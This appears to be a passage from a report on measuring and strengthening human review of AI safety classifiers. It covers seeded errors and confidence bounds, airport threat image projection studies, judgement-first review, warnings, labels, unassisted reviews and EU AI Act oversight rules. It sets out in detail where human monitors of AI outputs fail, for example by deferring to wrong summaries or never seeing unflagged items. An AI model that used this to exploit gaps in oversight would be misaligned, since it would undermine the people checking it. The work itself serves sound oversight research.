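A seeded error is a known mistake that a company places in the review queue. To measure the conditional failure probability, the company has to seed cases that the machine gets wrong. If the classifier correctly flags a planted request, the company learns only how reviewers perform when the machine is right. It should therefore use requests that the classifier has really missed, or show reviewers a false "harmless" verdict on a planted request. Seeded errors may also help keep reviewers alert.

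It also matters where the company inserts the error. A harmful request placed directly in the reviewer's queue cannot test filtering, because it has already reached a person. The company should send some harmful test requests through the whole pipeline and count any that never reach a reviewer as misses.

Small tests can give false confidence. Suppose reviewers catch all 30 seeded errors. If their true miss rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 9.5%. The company can therefore be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below about 10%. When reviewers miss none, dividing 3 by the number of seeded errors gives roughly the same limit.

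| Seeded errors | Missed | Highest miss rate consistent with the result, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 10% |
| 30 | 3 | 24% |
| 100 | 0 | 3% |
| 100 | 10 | 16% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |

A company that wants to claim a conditional failure probability of 1% therefore needs its reviewers to catch every one of about 300 seeded errors. Littlewood and colleagues observed that many software projects set reliability targets that their planned testing is too small to confirm. It takes less evidence to show that reviewers do badly. If they miss 16 of 30 errors, the company can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is above a third.

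These calculations treat each result as separate evidence. Thirty results would reveal little about other errors if they all came from the same planted error, or about other reviewers if they all came from one person. A company should use many different errors and spread them across its staff.

#### The same cases with and without the tool

Seeded errors can show that reviewers fail, but not whether the tool misled them. To find out, a company can have reviewers judge the same cases with and without the tool, as the mammography researchers did. If their performance differs little on the cases the tool got wrong, as with the older software, hiding its output would achieve little. A large difference, as in Taib and colleagues' experiment, suggests that the tool strongly influences reviewers.

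The order of the two rounds, with and without the tool, should be random, as it was in the older trial, so that practice or fatigue is not mistaken for an effect of the tool. The rounds should also be spaced apart, because reviewers may remember the cases. The radiologists Nooshin Abbasi and Catherine Giess, whose editorial AuntMinnie summarises, argue that researchers should evaluate complete diagnostic systems and not algorithms alone. Comparing readings with and without the tool does this for a system of one reader and one tool.

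#### Audits of unflagged items

The fault tree also needs the machine's own miss rate, m. To estimate it, a company can have people examine a random sample of the items the machine did not flag. They should not see a model's label or summary when they do this.

Harmful items are usually rare, so the sample has to be large. Suppose a platform has about a million posts, and its classifier flags 900 that break the rules. Staff examine 10,000 unflagged posts and find no violations. As many as 3 in 10,000 unflagged posts could still be violations, or about 300 in total. If so, the classifier missed 300 of 1,200 violating posts, a miss rate of 25%.

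The platform could examine more of the posts that scored just below the threshold and weight the results to correct for this. But it should still include posts that the classifier confidently passed, because the usual process gives nobody a chance to notice mistakes among them.

### Whether seeded errors resemble real ones

Littlewood and colleagues point out that test results predict reliability only if the test cases are statistically representative of real use. Airports have long dealt with this problem. Many use threat image projection (TIP), which adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags, and records whether the screener detects it.

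Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million projections that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. For each standard deviation increase in a screener's threat image projection score, the odds of detecting a real item in the covert tests were nearly 50% higher.

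However, the projected images were easier to detect than the items in the covert tests, of which screeners detected 79%. Buser and colleagues therefore warn that a screener with a TIP score of 90% will not necessarily detect 90% of real threats. If a company's reviewers caught 90% of seeded errors but only 79% of real ones, the company would estimate a miss rate of 10% when the true rate was 21%.

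Some projected images look artificial. A bomb may seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated 34% of projected images as having a visible artefact or an unrealistic scenario. The share was 8% when the system projected the threat into a piece of baggage and 65% when it used loose items in a tray.

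The same researchers then tested whether these flaws gave the threats away. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), 83 screeners examined 600 of the images in a simulated task. Threats at odd angles were easier to detect, but threats that seemed to pass through other objects were not. The researchers calculated that without the odd angles, the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%. The effect is small, so removing visible flaws would probably not be enough to make seeded errors as hard to detect as real ones.

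Screeners may also learn to recognise the images. Average TIP scores at the airport Buser and colleagues studied rose over the four years. The rise could reflect greater skill or familiarity with the images, although the airport said it replaced at least 10% of them each year. As the scores approached 90%, they became less useful for telling screeners apart. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, had already recommended a large library of representative threats.

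Comparing individuals takes a lot of data. Buser and colleagues found that each screener needed about 100 projections for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between screeners. They consider this enough for a first indication but recommend at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the screener. If a content reviewer handled 200 conversations a day and 3% contained seeded errors, the reviewer would need about 17 working days to see 100 of them.

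The airport studies measured something simpler than AI-assisted review. The X-ray machines in Buser and colleagues' study had no automated explosive detection, so screeners had no automated judgment to follow. A company testing AI-assisted reviewers has to make both the harmful item and the machine's mistaken output realistic. Reviewers might catch a dangerous request more easily when a staff member has clumsily faked its summary than when a model has misread the request by mistake.

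The company can check this by comparing its reviewers' results on invented errors and on real ones from the past. In *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation* (2000), Monichetti and Snyder planned a similar comparison of real and projected threats for the US aviation authority. If reviewers catch a larger share of the invented errors than of the real ones, the invented errors are too easy. Past errors are more realistic, but the company can use only those that somebody found. Undiscovered errors may be harder to catch, so a miss rate based on seeded errors is more likely to be too low than too high.

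## Ways to keep the human judgement separate, and how well they work

A company can try to reduce its reviewers' dependence on AI by hiding the AI's answer until the reviewer has decided, warning reviewers that the AI makes mistakes, or giving them cases and evidence that the AI did not select. Experiments on hiding the answer and on warnings have had mixed results. The evidence for the other remedies is mostly indirect.

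### Judgement-first review

In judgement-first review, the reviewer records a decision before seeing the AI's output and may revise the decision afterwards. This forces the reviewer to examine the evidence and makes the AI's answer a second opinion rather than a starting point. Psychologists call this kind of measure "cognitive forcing". *To trust or to think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that it can reduce over-reliance on AI.

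A laboratory experiment by Trafton Drew and colleagues at the University of Utah also supports the idea. According to AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography*, students searched artificial images for a perfect letter T among similar shapes, a stand-in for looking for cancers. With ordinary detection software, they were much less likely to find a target the software had missed, especially when only 10% of the images contained a target. In a second experiment, 31 other students saw the software's finding only after selecting an area. The software's misses did not affect these students, and the software helped slightly when targets were rare but not when half the images contained one.

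With this design, the software assesses only areas the reader has already selected, so it cannot point out any the reader overlooked. Pointing those out was the original purpose of having software mark mammograms.

The most direct test with doctors was less encouraging. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them the AI was 96% accurate, but set its recommendations to be right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half the physicians answered before seeing each recommendation and could then change their answer. The other half saw the recommendation first.

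The researchers had predicted that the judgement-first group would overrule more of the wrong recommendations. That group did no better overall, and in the last block it scored 52%, against 65% for the other group. The AI was always wrong in that block and there were only two possible answers, so every error meant agreeing with the AI. The conditional failure probability was therefore 48% with judgement-first review and 35% without it.

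This is weak evidence that judgement-first review does harm. The groups had only 24 people each, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from about 27 points against judgement-first review to 2 points in its favour. In the last block, the researchers changed more than the AI's accuracy. They also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that the system had failed. Both groups could replay the recordings as often as they liked, so the physicians who saw the AI first could still form their own view. Still, the trial showed no sign of the benefit the researchers expected.

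In the judgement-first group, the physicians' first answers did not get significantly worse as the AI deteriorated, but their final answers did, so some physicians must have replaced right answers with wrong ones. The physicians' confidence in their own answers also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led them to doubt themselves rather than the system. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, though 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes.

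#### Counting the first answer

If the reviewer's first answer is the independent one, a company could stop the reviewer from changing it. When that answer disagrees with the AI's, the case would go to someone else. The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD used a similar arrangement, in which the AI could send cases to a consensus meeting.

This helps only if the person who settles the disagreement does not favour the AI. In the British mammography experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers working alone found 71 in 100 of the cancers that the AI missed. If a second person who sees both opinions sided with the AI half the time, they would dismiss about 36 of those 71, and about 65 in 100 would go undetected. That is slightly more than the 61 in 100 that readers in the experiment missed when they saw the AI's marks.

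Judgement-first review also takes longer, and every disagreement needs another reviewer. Reviewers may take less care over their first answer if they know an AI will check it. Britain's Process Safety Leadership Group gave a similar warning about people who know a colleague will check their work. But Schlicker and colleagues point out that making an unaided judgement each time could help doctors keep their skills.

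The procedure does not stop the model from filtering what the reviewer sees. A misuse investigator who reads the model's summary before deciding has not made a separate judgement, even if they haven't yet seen its verdict.

### Warnings and training

Giving reviewers a warning takes much less effort. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked 175 university students to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue by judging whether most of the cells were dark or light. An AI recommended a diagnosis for each of 60 samples and was wrong on the ten with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. The students then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

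| What the students were told about the AI | Errors on the 40/60 samples, with the AI | Errors on the 40/60 samples, after the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% |

The first two messages contain the same information. The one about errors seemed to work better, but the only statistically significant difference was between the first and last groups, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted task. All three groups did about equally well on samples where the AI was right, so the warning had no visible downside.

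Knowing that the AI makes mistakes was not enough by itself to keep the students' judgement separate. Those who received no accuracy figure later estimated that 22% of its recommendations had been wrong, close to the true figure of 17%, so they had evidently noticed its mistakes. They still followed it on many of the samples where it was wrong.

In a second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias in AI also helped. A third experiment added a group who worked without AI, and they made fewer errors than people who had both the AI and the warning. A warning can therefore reduce the AI's influence without restoring the judgement people would have made alone.

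Warnings may also work less well when what people are looking for is rare. In laboratory experiments, people with no medical training searched mammograms using software that marked possible cancers. A mild warning that the software could cause them to miss cancers had no detectable effect. A stronger warning, that the marks were often wrong and should be ignored, reduced missed cancers on images marked in the wrong place when half of all the images contained a cancer, but not significantly when only one in ten did. Requests for help planning an attack make up far less than a tenth of a chatbot's traffic.

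Training has similar limits. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, wrong advice lowered doctors' scores even though all of them had taken a course on AI. General warnings and courses also do not show reviewers which outputs to doubt. The traffic lights in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* flagged doubtful outputs and helped, although they depended on other models.

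A company has little reason not to warn its reviewers, but it should lower the failure probability in its risk estimate only if it has measured an improvement from the warning.

### The effort of rejecting an answer

Accepting an AI's answer usually takes one click, while rejecting it may mean writing a better one. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether this extra effort matters. They asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions, though the researchers had chosen the figures themselves. Half the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to supply the right one.

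The people who had to supply the right figure accepted more of the AI's wrong figures but rejected fewer of its right ones, so their accuracy was no lower (68%, against 66% for the others). Whether the extra work is worthwhile therefore depends on which mistake is worse. If a safety reviewer's main task is to catch what the AI missed, it is a bad idea to require a written reason only for overruling the AI. The company could also require an equally short reason for agreeing with the AI, though the experiment did not test that.

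In the same experiment, a bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. It also did not matter whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong, which suggests that a few early errors will not make reviewers permanently alert.

Attitudes to AI mattered more. Among participants who had completed a survey about AI a week earlier, the more sceptical ones were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong figures, although they also rejected more right ones. A company could include sceptics in its review team. But the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about these people may explain their results. Sceptics might also become less sceptical after months with a tool that is usually right.

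The type of error made the largest difference. Participants caught 82% of misprints and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to recognise, even though the rules were on every screen. The conditional failure probability thus ranged from 18% to 69%. Making the AI's answer easier to compare with the source should help with misprints, but it will not help much with mistakes that the reviewer lacks the knowledge to recognise. Nobody in the experiment worked without the AI's figures, so the results do not show how much of this failure was due to the AI's influence.

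### Telling reviewers that advice comes from an AI

Another inexpensive measure is to label AI advice clearly, so that people know to check it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which the researchers attributed at random to either a colleague or an AI grading system. The suggested mark was always wrong, because the work deserved either an 8 or a 2.

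When the suggested mark was too low, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI rather than a colleague. After statistical adjustment, their own marks were about 0.3 points further from the fair mark, which made the gap 22% larger. When the suggested mark was too high, the label made no significant difference. Labels can therefore weaken a human check for one kind of error but not the opposite kind.

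A checklist showed the teachers which of the five answers were correct, so they had enough information to work out the fair mark with simple arithmetic. Goulas and colleagues found that the teachers' view of the grader's ability accounted for much of the difference, but they measured that view after the teachers had marked the work, so the finding is weaker evidence that the view caused the difference.

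The label also mattered less than the suggested mark itself. Even when the low mark was labelled as a colleague's, teachers ended up about 1.4 points from the fair mark on average. For the high mark, the gap was between 1.8 and 1.9 points with either label. Hiding the suggested mark might help more than changing its label, but the experiment had no group without a suggestion to confirm this.

Labels did help in the screening study by Sossavi and colleagues, where second readers corrected more errors when they knew who the first reader was. Radiologists may have learned from experience which mistakes an AI tends to make. Companies can't predict how a label will affect their reviewers without knowing what those reviewers believe about the tool.

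### Original evidence and a different model

Giving reviewers the original evidence is the most direct remedy for a misleading summary, but people often do not make full use of it. The emissions checkers had the original tables and the Greek teachers had a list of the right answers, but like the British mammography readers, they still let many errors stand. A company should record whether reviewers open the original material, not just whether they can. It also has to give them time to read it. If a reviewer takes one minute to read a summary and 20 minutes to read the conversation behind it, reading every conversation would require about 20 times as many staff.

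When reviewers cannot read everything in full, the company can at least use different models for the classifier and the reviewer's summary, so that one model's misreading of a request does not affect both. The two tools are still not independent, because leading models from different companies tend to share errors. Shin's experiment, in which one developer's model recovered the dangers that another's had left out of its reports, is encouraging but covered only 24 cases.

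Those results compare models with other models. A company could test whether a different tool improves human review by taking requests its classifier has missed and randomly assigning reviewers to summaries from either model. Using a different tool would require a second supplier and might cause more false alarms, particularly if the company chose a weaker model because its errors are less similar.

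### A random share of unassisted reviews

A company can also have reviewers judge a random share of cases without any AI output. This lets the company compare assisted and unassisted work over time, and keeps reviewers in practice in case the AI has to be switched off.

Making 10% of reviews unassisted gives little direct protection. In the British experiment, reviewers missed 29% of the AI's errors when unassisted and 61% when assisted. At those rates, the change would lower the overall share of AI errors that reviewers miss only from 61% to about 58%. Reviewers working unassisted would also lose the AI's help on the cases it gets right. The company can avoid most of that loss by recording the reviewer's unassisted answer, then showing the AI's output and sending disagreements to a second reviewer.

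A reviewer who has worked with an AI may also carry its mistakes into unassisted work. In the first experiment by Vicente and Matute, students who knew nothing about the AI's accuracy still misclassified 19% of the 40/60 samples (40% dark cells, 60% light) after the AI was gone, but only 3% of samples with the opposite proportions, which should have been equally easy. But the physicians in the heart-sound trial kept up their unaided performance while the AI's advice got worse. Both experiments were short, and neither shows what happens over months of routine use.

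The Polish colonoscopy figures are a reason to have reviewers do some of their work without AI, but they do not show how much. A company could start with a small share and increase it if the unassisted results get worse. It would also need to compare against some reviewers who have never used the tool, because the AI's lasting influence on the others would affect both their assisted and unassisted work.

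### Sampling what the AI did not flag

Reviewers who work through the usual queue without AI help still don't see the items that never reached it. To find those, people have to check a random sample of what the AI passed. Pinterest's measurement system shows that a platform can sample such content every day, although a language model does most of the labelling.

Like unassisted reviews, checking a sample of unflagged posts catches few errors directly. Suppose a classifier misses 100 violating posts among a million that it does not flag. Reviewers who examine 1% of the million would expect to find one of the 100, and at 30 seconds a post, they would need about 83 hours. But that one post may reveal a kind of violation that the classifier consistently misses, and the company can then search for similar posts or retrain the classifier. The sample also shows whether the number of missed posts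 is growing.

Sampling also raises privacy concerns when the items are conversations, as Anthropic's researchers pointed out. A company might sample only the accounts or features where a missed harm would be worst, but it could not then apply the resulting miss rate to everything else.

### Seeded errors as a way to maintain attention

Seeded errors measure how often reviewers fail, and they might also make reviewers fail less often. Reviewers who see almost nothing but harmless cases have little reason to expect the next one to be dangerous. In Anthropic's test, testers blocked fewer planted commands after a long run of harmless requests. The software's misses also hurt the Utah students' performance more when targets were rare.

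Even with seeding, harmful cases would be uncommon. If 1 conversation in 1,000 is harmful and the company seeds 3% of the queue, reviewers meet about 31 harmful conversations in every 1,000. That is a large increase, but still well below the 10% at which the Utah students did worse. Feedback may matter more than the increase, because reviewers can learn immediately that they missed a seeded error but may never find out that they missed a real attack.

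The airport results do not settle whether seeding keeps people alert, because the screeners may have learned to recognise the seeded images. A better test would compare reviewers who receive seeded errors with reviewers who do not, using real errors that neither group has seen.

Seeding takes review time, and reviewers who expect tests may reject more harmless cases. The company must also keep the planted items out of its classifier's training data and make sure nobody acts on them as if they were real.

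### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires some of this in general terms. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or override its output, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed the Act's high-risk rules, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

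Awareness is a modest requirement, since people in the experiments who were warned still did worse than people without AI. The Act does not specify how many of the machine's errors an overseer must catch. Vicente and Matute similarly criticise current legislation for relying on human supervision without defining what would make it adequate.

Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to decide complaints about content moderation under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. It does not require the staff to judge the post before seeing any automated recommendation.

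#### Two people checking the same output

The AI Act goes further for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a list of wanted people. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

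Two people can follow the rule and still make the same mistake. Suppose a system wrongly matches passers-by to photographs on a watchlist, and two staff members check each match in separate rooms. If they can't see the system's confidence score, each wrongly confirms 10% of the false matches. Half of the false matches have a very high score. If both people can see the score, they accept those matches without looking closely and check the rest as carefully as before.

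| On false matches | Score hidden, checks independent | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Each person wrongly confirms | 10% | 55% |
| Both wrongly confirm | 1% | 50.5% |
| The two people agree | 82% | 91% |

The second person reduces wrongful confirmations from 10% to 1% when the score is hidden, but only from 55% to 50.5% when it is visible, even though the two people never spoke to each other. An auditor would find two signatures on every confirmed match and might take the higher rate of agreement with the score visible as a sign of quality. Beck and colleagues warn that in data labelling, agreement between people can overstate accuracy if they all saw the same AI suggestion.

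The operator could make the checks more independent by hiding the score from both people. It could also show one of them the camera image with several similar faces from the watchlist, without revealing which one the system had chosen. A blurred image might still mislead both people. The two-person rule protects passers-by from false matches, but it can't catch a wanted person whom the system failed to match, because neither reviewer would see that person.
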